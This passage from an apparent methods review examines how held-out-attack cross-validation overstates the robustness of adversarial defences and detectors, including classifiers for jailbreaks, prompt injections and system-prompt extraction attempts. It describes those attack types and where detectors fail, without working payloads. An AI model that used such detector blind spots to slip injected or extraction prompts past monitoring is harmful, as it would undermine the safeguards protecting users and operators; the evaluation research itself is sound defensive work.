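These attacks also do similar damage. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) measured how large a change each attack needed to push a digit classifier's accuracy below 1%. On a scale from 0 to 1, BIM needed 0.28, PGD and APGD with the usual loss both needed 0.29, and APGD with its second loss needed 0.24. Changing the loss therefore made more difference than adding a random start.

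A defence may need to learn little to pass such a test. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* describes a detector of altered face photographs that adapts CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and text. The paper trains the detector on one of eight gradient-based attacks at a time and tests it on all eight. After training on FGSM alone, the detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient attacks.

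That average appears to cover only the attacks most closely related to FGSM. The full results include two attacks on which the detector did worse: TIFGSM, a variant of FGSM designed to transfer better between models, and TIPIM, which hides people's identity from face-recognition systems. The FGSM-trained detector scored 98.39% on TIFGSM and 94.47% on TIPIM, which brings its average over all seven unseen attacks down to 98.8%. Its macro-F1 on TIPIM, which gives unaltered and adversarial images equal weight regardless of their numbers, was only 84.39%.

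The other six attacks are almost interchangeable. A detector trained on any one of them scored at least 99.53% on each of the others. If leave-one-attack-out cross-validation held out one of the six, the other five would still be in the training set, so the score would almost certainly be above 99%. This would happen in six of the eight folds, so the average would hide any weakness against TIPIM.

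Testing on attacks less similar to those used in training can separate good detectors from bad ones. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, trained on FGSM-type and PGD examples, reached 97.5% accuracy on CW, while four other detectors scored between 49.5% and 90%.

### How many attacks are there?

The number of folds depends on what counts as one attack, and there is no agreed answer. Sheatsley and colleagues show how arbitrary the count can be. They took well-known attacks apart and found that most of the parts are interchangeable:

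- four losses, including one that uses the network's raw score directly
- three rules for deciding which pixels matter most, one of which leaves the gradient as it is
- three distance measures
- a random start, or none
- a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid, or none
- four optimisers, which decide how each step uses the gradient

Every combination of the options for each part of an attack gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. Two of the 576, BIM and PGD, differ in only one part.

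If each combination counts as an attack, the full rotation has 576 folds, each with 575 attacks in training. That is 331,200 times the work of training on one attack. Pan and Yao measured 6,954 seconds for one PGD training on CIFAR-10, and at that rate the full rotation would take about 73 years. The result would also have little value, because the training set would always contain twelve attacks that differ from the held-out one in a single part.

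Sheatsley and colleagues also found that some parts of an attack matter much more than others. Under the $L_\infty$ distance on MNIST, attacks that used the change of variables were clearly worse than those that did not. When they ranked all the attacks under each distance measure, the rankings did not carry over from one measure to another. Two attacks with different distance measures are therefore better candidates for separate folds than two that differ only in their starting point.

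But which attacks work best can depend on whether the model is defended. In one comparison on MNIST, the ten best attacks against an undefended network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. Experimenters who group similar attacks by testing them on an undefended network may therefore group them badly for a defended one.

### Sorting attacks into families

Holding out whole families of attacks avoids near-duplicates, but the experimenter first has to sort the attacks into families. The simplest way is to group them by mechanism, which needs no experiments, though the boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM form one family. CW, DeepFool and FAB, which search for the smallest successful change, form another. Attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, form a third. AutoAttack combines attacks from all three families,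 so the experimenter has to split it into its four parts or keep it out of training altogether.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AED-PADA*, grouped attacks by the traces they leave. They wanted to choose varied training attacks for a detector, and worked in three steps:

1. Train a network to give examples of the same attack similar internal features, and examples of different attacks dissimilar ones.
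2. For each pair of attacks, measure how far their features overlap.
3. Divide the attacks into groups so that overlap is high within a group and low between groups. A standard score picks the number of groups, with a minimum of three.

They did this with ten attacks on CIFAR-10, once for each of two image networks. DIM and SI-NI-FGSM are also variants of FGSM, while ILA and YA-ILA work on a network's internal features.

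| Network | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | FGSM, PGD, MIM, DIM, SI-NI-FGSM | BIM, ILA, YA-ILA | CW, DeepFool |
| VGG-16 | FGSM, MIM, DIM | BIM, PGD, ILA, YA-ILA | CW, DeepFool, SI-NI-FGSM |

CW and DeepFool fall into the same group on both networks, as grouping by mechanism would predict. PGD and BIM fall into different groups on ResNet-18, even though they differ only in PGD's random start. The random start makes up much of a PGD perturbation here because changes were limited to two colour levels. This may be why the network could distinguish the two attacks. A rotation based on the ResNet-18 groups would hold out BIM while training on PGD, which is the problem grouping is meant to solve.

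Peng and colleagues then trained detectors on three attacks at a time and tested them on seven new ones. On ResNet-18, training on attacks from three different groups gave an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 92.2% for three attacks from the same group. On VGG-16 the difference was only 0.4 points, and on both networks some same-group sets beat some mixed ones. The choice of attack within a group also mattered. With FGSM and BIM fixed, replacing CW with DeepFool lowered accuracy on ResNet-18 from 94.6% to 93.4%. That loss of 1.2 points is not much smaller than the average gain of 1.7 points from mixing groups. So an experimenter who keeps one attack per group to save computation has to choose that attack carefully.

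For cross-validation, the most relevant question is whether training on one attack already protects against another. An experimenter can measure this directly. Write $\theta_{\{i\}}$ for a defence trained on attack $A_i$ alone, and let

$$g_{ij} = R(\theta_{\{j\}}, A_j) - R(\theta_{\{i\}}, A_j).$$

This is the accuracy lost on $A_j$ by training on $A_i$ instead of $A_j$ itself. If both $g_{ij}$ and $g_{ji}$ are close to zero, the two attacks belong in the same family. In the face-image results, using detection accuracy for $R$, the loss from training on FGSM and testing on BIM is −0.04 points. The loss is 5.0 points from FGSM to TIPIM but only 0.4 from TIFGSM to TIPIM. TIFGSM and TIPIM therefore look like one family, and the other six attacks look like another.

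This takes one training run on each attack, so 7 runs for seven attacks, compared with the equivalent of 42 for the full rotation. One drawback is that the experimenter has to fix in advance how small a loss counts as zero, since otherwise they could choose the families that give the best final score. Another is that the families may change with the strength of the attacks. In a repeat of the face-image test at a second strength, the detector trained on FGSM scored 99.67% on TIPIM, and most of the gap disappeared.

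### Leaving out a whole family

Grouping the attacks by mechanism would not be enough to fix the small cross-validation, because all four belong to one family, and holding out that family would leave no attacks to train on. Zhang and colleagues would have had to add other kinds of attack, such as CW and JSMA, which they already used in their main tests.

They did, however, run something close to one fold of a leave-one-family-out test when they removed the targeted attacks from MID's pool. MID's CIFAR-10 accuracy on targeted attacks fell sharply. The four-attack rotation, in which MID never scored below 59%, could not have revealed this weakness.

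Families are rarely the same size. Of the twelve attacks in the main tests, eight follow the sign of the gradient if targeted and untargeted versions count separately. Holding out that family leaves only CW, JSMA and AutoAttack for training, and AutoAttack would have to be removed too because it contains two versions of PGD. A low score in that fold could come from the small training set as much as from the novelty of the attacks. A fairer comparison would train a second model on the same number of attacks, including one from the held-out family. An average over folds also gives a family of one attack the same weight as a family of eight, so the experimenter should report each family's score.

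Rotations of either kind are still unusual for adversarial training. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) is an exception. It trains classifiers that recognise faked images and video on two attacks, measures how often a third succeeds, and concludes that training should cover as wide a range of attacks as possible. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) is more typical. It uses seven attacks to test a network that restores attacked images, but only one of them, DeepFool, was missing from training, and the paper does not hold out each of the others in turn.

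Designers of detectors hold out families more often, though they sometimes call the test "leave-one-attack-out", as *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* does. The effect on scores varies widely. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a detector of network intrusions caught at least 94.6% of slightly altered versions of known attacks, but an average of only 22.8% of attacks from held-out families. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* still caught 99.98% of attempts from held-out families.

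## Detectors, where holding out each attack is affordable

Designers of detectors can hold out every attack in turn with a small fraction of the compute this would take in adversarial training, because they can reuse stored adversarial examples in every fold and the detector is usually small.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, for example, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity tested classifiers that flag hostile prompts. Fomin ran about 105,000 prompts through a language model and recorded its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. This step was slow but was needed only once per model. The main classifier is a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each activation, and training it for a new fold takes minutes. With the largest language model, Llama-3.3-70B, Fomin saved computation by skipping ordinary cross-validation and running only the held-out test.

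Some detectors have no weights to train, so each fold only requires resetting an alarm threshold. But Fomin warns that the folds could take too much compute if each one required fine-tuning a large classifier. Stored examples are also not enough when attackers adapt to the detector.

### Altered attacks and new ones

A complete rotation can be quick. In November 2026, Abdulhamid Zaro of Hebron University published *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, which holds out six families of network attack in turn. Zaro trained four detectors seven times each, once on all the families and once without each of them, and did this with each of five seeds. The main run's 140 trainings took 76 minutes on one Nvidia T4 graphics card, or about half a minute each, including the time spent attacking the detectors.

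Labelled examples of new attacks are scarce, so researchers sometimes alter known attacks to stand in for "zero-day" attacks, which nobody has seen before. Zaro planned to do this, and added the held-out families only to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones. They did not, and the mismatch became the subject of the paper.

The data come from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of network traffic recorded over five days. Each record, called a flow, uses 82 numbers to describe one connection, such as the sizes and timing of its packets. The six attack families are denial of service (DoS, which overloads a server), distributed denial of service (DDoS, which does so from many machines), port scans that look for open services, password guessing, botnet traffic and attacks on websites.

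Two of the detectors combine decision trees. The random forest averages the predictions of 100 trees. XGBoost builds 300 trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The other two detectors are small neural networks, one a convolutional network and the other a transformer designed for tables. Zaro set every detector's threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would raise an alarm.

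For the altered attacks, Zaro changed only the 42 features that attackers largely control, such as the size and timing of their own packets, and left the server's replies unchanged. The limit on these changes allowed a typical feature to roughly double. The methods included FGSM, PGD and searches that repeatedly query the detector, one of them designed for trees. The first row of the table gives each detector's lowest detection rate under any of these methods, and the other rows give detection rates for families absent from training, all in per cent.

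| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, altered | 99.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Held-out families, average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |
| DoS | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| DDoS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scans | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet traffic | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
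| Website attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |

Using the first row to estimate the second would give an error of 24 to 72 points. The gap appeared for every detector with every seed. Blends of flows from two known families were no better as a substitute for new attacks, since the detectors still caught 70.6% to 94.8% of the blends.

The first row is not much help in choosing a detector either. The trees correctly rank above the neural networks, but the two tree detectors tie at 99.7%, even though XGBoost catches only about half as many attacks from new families as the random forest does.

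All four detectors caught every DDoS flow, probably because the similar DoS family was still in their training data. But when DoS was held out, the neural networks missed about 96% of its flows, even though they had trained on DDoS.

The averages also hide large differences between seeds. The transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. When port scans were held out, the random forest caught more than 80% of them with two seeds and less than 26% with the other three. With a single run per fold, conclusions about these families could have depended heavily on the seed.

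### How well the gap holds up

A robustness score may be high only because the attacks used to measure it were weak. Zaro ruled this out for the tree detectors with an exact search, which either finds a permitted change that lets a flow evade the detector or proves that none exists. In samples of up to 200 flows per family and seed, at least 99.8% of attack flows could not be hidden from the random forest by any permitted change, and practically none could be hidden from XGBoost. There is no such proof for the neural networks, so a better attack might narrow their gap.

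The size of the permitted change matters more. When Zaro let a typical feature grow or shrink about fivefold, the convolutional network's detection rate on altered attacks fell to 18.7%, below its 25.8% average on held-out families. Zaro treats this limit as a stress test because few attackers could make such large changes. Still, the gap between the two scores depends on the limit as well as the detector, and a loose enough limit could close or reverse it. Even then, the two scores would measure different things.

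Several other checks made little difference:

- The first row pools all flows, so the large DoS and DDoS families dominate it, while the held-out average counts each family equally. Averaging both by family gives gaps of 23 to 66 points.
- Most altered flows contained contradictory numbers, such as a byte rate that did not match the total bytes and the duration. Correcting these after every step gives gaps of 24 to 70 points.
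- The random split can put flows from one attack session in both training and test data. Training on earlier flows and testing on later ones gives gaps of 29 to 62 points for the three detectors that Zaro tested this way.

Weighting the held-out families by their number of test flows matters more, because the detectors catch DoS and DDoS comparatively easily. This weighting reduces the gap to 15 points for the random forest, but the transformer's gap is still 58 points.

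Zaro also repeated the experiment on traffic from a 2018 dataset, using three detectors and three seeds. Average detection of held-out families was 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the convolutional network. The gap appeared again, but XGBoost's was less than half as large as before. The direction of the result therefore seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the data.

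Detectors built for unfamiliar inputs did not solve the problem. Two that learned only from harmless traffic caught, on average, 10.5% and 4.6% of the attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Zaro also trained versions of the tree detectors that name the type of attack and raise an alarm when they are unsure that traffic is harmless. This raised XGBoost's average from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

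The botnet and website families had only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, and Zaro draws no conclusions about either. The neural networks were small and trained for only ten epochs, so larger ones might generalise better. Zaro altered recorded features, not real packets, and even the corrected flows may be impossible to produce on a network. Zaro did not test adversarial training, so it is still unknown whether training on altered attacks would help against new families.

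### Holding out a dataset instead of an attack

Fomin also found that ordinary tests were too optimistic, but held out whole datasets instead. Some of the 18 public datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* contain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as emails) or attempts to extract secrets, while others contain only harmless text. Fomin merged one tiny dataset with a closely related one and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

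The main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hostile prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC of classifiers that take the activations of four language models as input.

| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | Each dataset held out |
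|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the published scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. For the three models other than Llama, Fomin used held-out accuracy to choose which layer to read, so those held-out scores are probably a little too high and the true gaps a little wider.

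The four classifiers score almost the same under ordinary cross-validation. Their scores differ more when whole datasets are held out, and the differences are larger still on individual datasets. When InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, was left out of training, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of its injections and the smaller Qwen classifier caught none.

One likely reason for the gap is that the datasets are easy to recognise. Six of the 17 contain only hostile prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises an email from the Enron collection can label it "harmless" without having learned anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's raw activations, and 96.6% of the time using features that another network had extracted from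 them to be more interpretable. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

This does not prove that recognising datasets causes the gap, and Fomin does not claim it does. Removing the 14 features that seemed most tied to particular datasets changed the score by only 0.1 points. Removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points, perhaps because those directions also carried information about attacks. None of seven standard remedies improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

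The way the AUC is calculated may also explain part of the gap. An AUC cannot be computed on a dataset with only one kind of prompt, so Fomin pools the scores of all 17 classifiers, and a score of 0.5 from one may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. But different scales cannot explain the whole gap, since the AUC within one dataset of injections was only 0.655.

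Holding out a dataset differs from holding out an attack, because a new dataset may contain a familiar kind of attack in an unfamiliar format, and a new attack may come in a format the detector knows well. Zaro kept the network and the recording method the same in every fold, so only the attack family was new. Fomin compared the two kinds of novelty by also holding out whole categories, each made up of several datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent with Llama-3.1-8B.

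| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

Holding out a whole category instead of a single dataset lowered the pooled AUC by another 2.8 points, after an initial drop of 8.4. Most of the total drop therefore comes from testing on a new source, even when similar attacks remain in the training data. Harmful requests are the exception, because the two datasets in that category are so similar that training on one prepared the classifier for the other. The small change for jailbreaks may be misleading, because two datasets outside that category also contain jailbreaks and apparently stayed in the training data.

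Removing related attacks from training can even help. Accuracy on one dataset of email injections rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also left out. Fomin suggests that those two datasets had supplied a confusing signal.

Holding out datasets also tests for false alarms on new kinds of harmless text, which holding out attacks does not. When the Enron emails were absent from training, Fomin's classifier wrongly flagged 17.4% of them. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found the same weakness in detectors that use a language model's internal signals. They set the threshold of one detector, MTK, to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, the same threshold gave between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. An experimenter who holds out only attacks, and always draws harmless examples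 from the same sources, would miss this increase.

### Two prompt detectors with very different scores

Two other detectors from 2026 show how far held-out scores can depend on the test. Alshaalan and Rodrigues, in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for text that an automated search has added to the end of a request to make a model comply. As the model reads a prompt, their detector measures how uncertain the model is about each next token (a word or part of a word). It compares that uncertainty with the typical level for the model's fixed instructions, which gives a standardised value $Z_t$ for token $t$, and keeps a running total:

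$$W_t = \max(0, \; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k).$$

Increasing the constant $k$, which is normally zero, makes the detector less sensitive. A brief rise in uncertainty soon fades from the total, but a lasting rise builds up until $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$ and triggers an alarm.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues held out one of their five attack families in each fold. Since the detector has no weights, they only had to reset $h$ each time. Across six language models, the average F1 was 0.47 on held-out families and between 0.77 and 0.85 in ordinary cross-validation.

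This looks like a serious failure to generalise, but much of the fall may be due to the numbers of prompts in the test. Ordinary cross-validation used equal numbers of hostile and harmless prompts, 1,012 of each. A held-out family has only 100 to 312 prompts, apparently tested against all the harmless ones. On LLaMA-2-7B, the published results imply that the detector catches about 85% of attacks and wrongly flags about 22% of harmless prompts. With equal numbers, those rates give an F1 of 0.82. With 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, exactly the same rates give

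$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 170}{2 \times 170 + 223 + 30} \approx 0.57,$$

where 170 is the number of attacks caught, 223 the number of false alarms and 30 the number of attacks missed. The F1 would therefore fall by 0.25 even if the new family were no harder to detect than the known ones.

The AUC hardly changed. With $k$ set to −0.5, it averaged 0.90 on held-out families and ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 in ordinary cross-validation. This is not evidence of generalisation either, because holding out a family changes only the detector's threshold, not the scores it gives to prompts, and AUC does not depend on the threshold. Detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate would have been more informative than either measure.

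The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* appears to have the opposite result. Nayan and colleagues designed the detector, called AdvGuard, to stop people from extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions, which they often do by sending many reworded versions of a request. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, so a series of rewordings forms a cluster while harmless queries mostly stay isolated. A small neural network then classifies the cluster by its shape and the strength of its links, without using the queries' text.

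Nayan and colleagues held out each of four attack families in turn. Recall (the share of attacks caught) was 100% on three families and 99.90% on the fourth, a mean of 99.98%, and there were no false alarms.

There is good reason why this detector might generalise. If its network never receives the wording, new wording cannot mislead it, and any attack that relies on repeated attempts will tend to leave a cluster. But the test was probably easy. Each fold used about 2,000 ready-made graphs, half of them attacks, whereas in the main experiments Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks from the same four families with nine times as many harmless queries. The complete system then detected between 91.14% and 100% of the attack queries, with false-alarm rates of up to 3.4%.

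The held-out scores are as good as or better than those in the main experiments, where nothing suggests that the attack families were new to the detector. New attacks are unlikely to be easier to catch than known ones, so the difference probably comes from the test. Repeating the rotation on the mixed streams would give a better measure of how well AdvGuard detects a new family.

### What makes a new attack easy to catch

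The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that reverses leave-one-attack-out cross-validation by adding examples of an attack to the detector's reference set instead of holding them out. MTK, the detector whose false alarms rose on real users' prompts, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half hostile. With Llama-3 as the language model, it caught 0.2% of prompts from one jailbreak family whose prompts end with machine-generated text. Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of the hostile references with different prompts built in the same way as that family's, and reset the threshold. Detection rose to 100%, but it stayed at 0.2% when the replacements were ordinary hostile prompts.

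A few similar training examples can therefore determine whether a detector misses an attack family completely or catches all of it, so near-identical attacks in the training set can greatly inflate a held-out score.

Adding a family can also worsen detection of others. On Llama-3, the same replacement lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another language model, detection of the added family itself fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A final detector trained on all known attacks may therefore do worse on some of them than expected from the rotation.

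The permitted rate of false alarms can matter just as much. With Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. AUC doesn't show such jumps because it averages over every threshold. On Llama-3, MTK's AUC for the family was 0.918 even though the detector caught almost none of it. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an average detection rate above 41.6% across the twelve families, although the best average AUC was 0.962.

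AUC would also have been a poor guide in the intrusion study. Averaged over the held-out families, it was 0.966 for XGBoost and 0.963 for the random forest, yet at a 1% false-alarm rate the random forest caught 76.2% and XGBoost 40.2%. This happened because XGBoost ranked many new attacks above most harmless traffic but below the 1% of it that scored as most suspicious. An operator could not lower the threshold far enough to catch those attacks, because on a network with a million harmless flows a day, even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms. Zaro therefore recommends reporting detection at a fixed, realistic false-alarm rate, with a separate result for each seed.

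### How widely researchers hold out attacks

Researchers in network security have held out attack classes for several years, though not routinely. Zaro cites a study by Sarhan and colleagues (2021) in which detectors caught most unseen classes but failed on some whose features differed sharply from the training attacks. Mu, Shi and Dogan (2026) hold out each type of attack in turn. Other researchers train or test detectors on synthetic "zero-day" samples without checking whether these behave like new attacks. Zaro searched two research databases and found no earlier study that tested the same detectors for both robustness to altered attacks and detection of new ones.

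Classifying hostile prompts is a newer field, and Fomin reports that researchers there had not adopted the practice of holding out whole datasets. The closest earlier work, a detector called TaskTracker, kept some types of attack out of training but drew its training and test data from the same underlying datasets.

Testing only on known attacks can also hide progress. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, train a detector to learn what harmless traffic looks like, using known attacks only for contrast. They report that its AUC was higher than that of earlier models by 0.061 for attack classes absent from training, but by less than 0.0001 for known ones.

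## What a held-out score says about a real attacker

Leave-one-attack-out cross-validation usually reports an average over existing attacks, but a real attacker can choose whichever attack works best or design a new one against the defence. This is the most serious objection to the procedure, and faster computers would not resolve it.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose an experimenter tests one model on $n$ images under $K$ attacks. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $k$, and 0 if it does not. The accuracy against attack $k$, and the mean over all the attacks, are

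$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{ik}, \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k .$$

In the same notation, the stricter measure that Ibrahim and colleagues use, which counts an image only if the model withstands every attack on it, is

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_k c_{ik} .$$

The lowest single score, $\min_k R_k$, lies between the two. It measures robustness against an attacker who knows which attack works best overall but must commit to it before seeing the image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, shows how far above $R_{\text{worst}}$ it can be. If 100 attacks each fool the model on a different one of 100 images, the score against each attack is 99%, but $R_{\text{worst}}$ is zero.

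The separate scores therefore only confine $R_{\text{worst}}$ to a range:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{k}(1 - R_k)\Big) \;\le\; R_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; \min_k R_k .$$

A model's mean score on held-out attacks can be far above its worst-case score. Ibrahim and colleagues trained one of their CIFAR-10 baselines on the average loss over PGD, DeepFool and CW. On four attacks absent from its training, the model scored 16.9% (a stronger PGD), 35.2% (a stronger DeepFool), 33.5% (AutoAttack under the $L_\infty$ limit) and 59.2% (AutoAttack under an $L_2$ limit), a mean of 36.2%. Against all four together it scored 16.9%, so, apart from rounding, every image that survived the stronger PGD also survived the other three attacks. These scores all come from one trained model, whereas in a cross-validation each would come from a different one.

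A very low score on one attack also has little effect on the mean. The same model scored 4.8% on the stronger CW attack, which Ibrahim and colleagues left out of their totals. Including that score would lower the mean only to 29.9%, but it would cap $R_{\text{worst}}$ at 4.8%.

The next table gives the three measures, in per cent, for all five CIFAR-10 defences they tuned, over the nine attacks counted in their totals. For some of the models, these nine include known attacks.

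| Training | Mean | Lowest single score | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD alone | 51.1 | 17.4 | 16.9 |
| PGD, DeepFool and CW | 44.9 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| The same, with the variance penalty | 51.5 | 28.2 | 23.5 |
| Multi-steepest descent | 50.4 | 17.9 | 16.5 |
| The same, with the variance penalty | 51.0 | 20.9 | 19.6 |

Four of the defences have means within about a point of one another, but their accuracy against all nine attacks together ranges from 16.5% to 23.5%. A designer who compared only the means would see almost no reason to prefer the variance penalty to plain training on PGD.

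These means also mix threat models, since the nine attacks use three distance measures and several limits. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected to the same practice in DEEPSEC, a published comparison of attacks and defences. A DEEPSEC score of 60% means that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they picked a distance measure at random ($L_\infty$ half the time) and then picked at random from the attacks that use it, which no attacker would do. On CIFAR-10, the defence that DEEPSEC's averages ranked first was less accurate under real attack, by every distance measure, than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

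A single attack with a generous limit can give every defence a low worst-case score. When all the scores are as low as the worst-case results of Dai and colleagues, a designer can learn little from them about which defence to choose. $R_{\text{worst}}$ is also not a limit on what an attacker can do. *Position* (2024) points out that an attacker can apply several kinds of change to one image in sequence, which none of the separate attacks would test.

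The held-out scores in a cross-validation come from different models, but the experimenter can compute $R_{\text{worst}}$ for each fold's model by running all $K$ attacks against it, including those it trained on. The lowest of the $K$ values of $R_{\text{worst}}$ is a more cautious summary than the mean of the held-out scores. Computing it takes $K^2$ attack runs instead of $K$, or 49 instead of 7 for seven attacks.

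### What known attacks can say about the next one

The mean would still be a reasonable forecast of average performance if the known attacks were a random sample of those the defence will face. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) works out how much an experimenter could conclude from such a sample. The paper deals with groups of people in economic experiments, but the same mathematics applies to attacks.

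Suppose there are $n$ known attacks, and the experimenter trains on every possible set of $r$ of them, testing each time on every attack left out. A new attack then arrives from the same population, against a defence trained on $r$ of the known attacks. The probability that it does no more damage than the worst result in the experiment is at least

$$\frac{n - r}{n + 1} .$$

In leave-one-attack-out cross-validation $r = n - 1$, so the guarantee is only $1/(n+1)$, or 12.5% for seven known attacks. Each fold uses seven attacks, six for training and one for testing. With the new attack there are eight in total, so there are eight ways to choose seven. The experimenter has results for only one of those eight sets, and the results for the others could all be worse. The true probability may be far higher than 12.5%, but the rotation cannot guarantee it.

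Training on one attack at a time and testing on the other six would raise the guarantee to 75%, but the guarantee would then apply to a defence trained on a single attack, which few people would want to deploy.

Attacks also fit the assumption of random sampling badly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that researchers have developed and tuned the existing attacks against existing defences, so these attacks may work poorly on a new defence even if it is weak. Andrews and colleagues extend their result to cases where future domains come from a different population. If any kind of attack may be up to $\Gamma$ times more or less common in future than among the known attacks, the guarantee falls to

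$$\frac{n - r}{n + \Gamma^2} .$$

With $\Gamma = 3$, the 75% becomes 37.5%. For a kind of attack that nobody has used before, $\Gamma$ has no upper limit, so there is no guarantee.

Near-identical attacks weaken the guarantee too, since an experimenter who counts seven versions of PGD as seven attacks learns, at best, about an eighth.

Even if the attacks were sampled independently at random from a larger population, the mean over a handful of folds would be very imprecise. For the baseline's four scores above, the usual 95% interval around the mean of 36.2% would run from about 9% to 64%.

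Scores from different folds are not independent either. With seven attacks, any two folds share five of their six training attacks, and usually the same training images. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that such overlap makes the usual intervals too narrow. In one of their simulations, with 90 data points, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31%. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that nominal 95% intervals achieved only 55% coverage on 2,047 tabular datasets. Both used random folds, and Roth leaves open whether the figure carries over to images. There is little reason to expect intervals from attack folds to be more accurate, since attack folds are usually fewer and differ more from one another.

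### Why evaluators prefer strong and adaptive attacks

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe robustness as a negative goal, because a defence succeeds only if no attack within the threat model can defeat it. They therefore ask designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences, assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, apart from easily replaced secrets such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. They see very limited value in testing only with existing attacks at default settings.

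Adaptive evaluation has overturned many published defences. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues counted 13 defences published after the guidelines whose robustness later proved to be overestimated.

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence, such as stopping after too few steps or relying on gradients that are mostly noise. Pintor and colleagues describe six such failures and a check for each. One check removes the limit on how much the image may change. The attacker could then replace the picture with one of something else, so if the attack still fails, the attack itself is faulty. They ran this check on six recent defences with good published results, five of them from RobustBench. For every defence, the attack failed on at least two of the ten images they sampled, which suggests that the published scores may be too high.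 They warn that passing all six checks does not prove a defence robust.

The same checks are needed in a cross-validation, where a faulty attack produces a high held-out score that looks exactly like successful generalisation.

Adaptive attacks take skilled work and are hard to standardise. On RobustBench, Croce and colleagues therefore combine a fixed test with room for adaptive ones:

- Each leaderboard for adversarial examples has one threat model. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, or the whole image by an $L_2$ distance of up to 0.5.
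- A model must have usable gradients, give the same answer every time it sees the same image, and run no optimisation while classifying. These are the rules that keep out defences which merely obstruct standard attacks.
- AutoAttack provides the standard score. Its software gives a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved.
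- After a warning, Croce and colleagues run adaptive attacks themselves. Anyone else may submit a stronger attack on any model, and the leaderboard also shows the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found.

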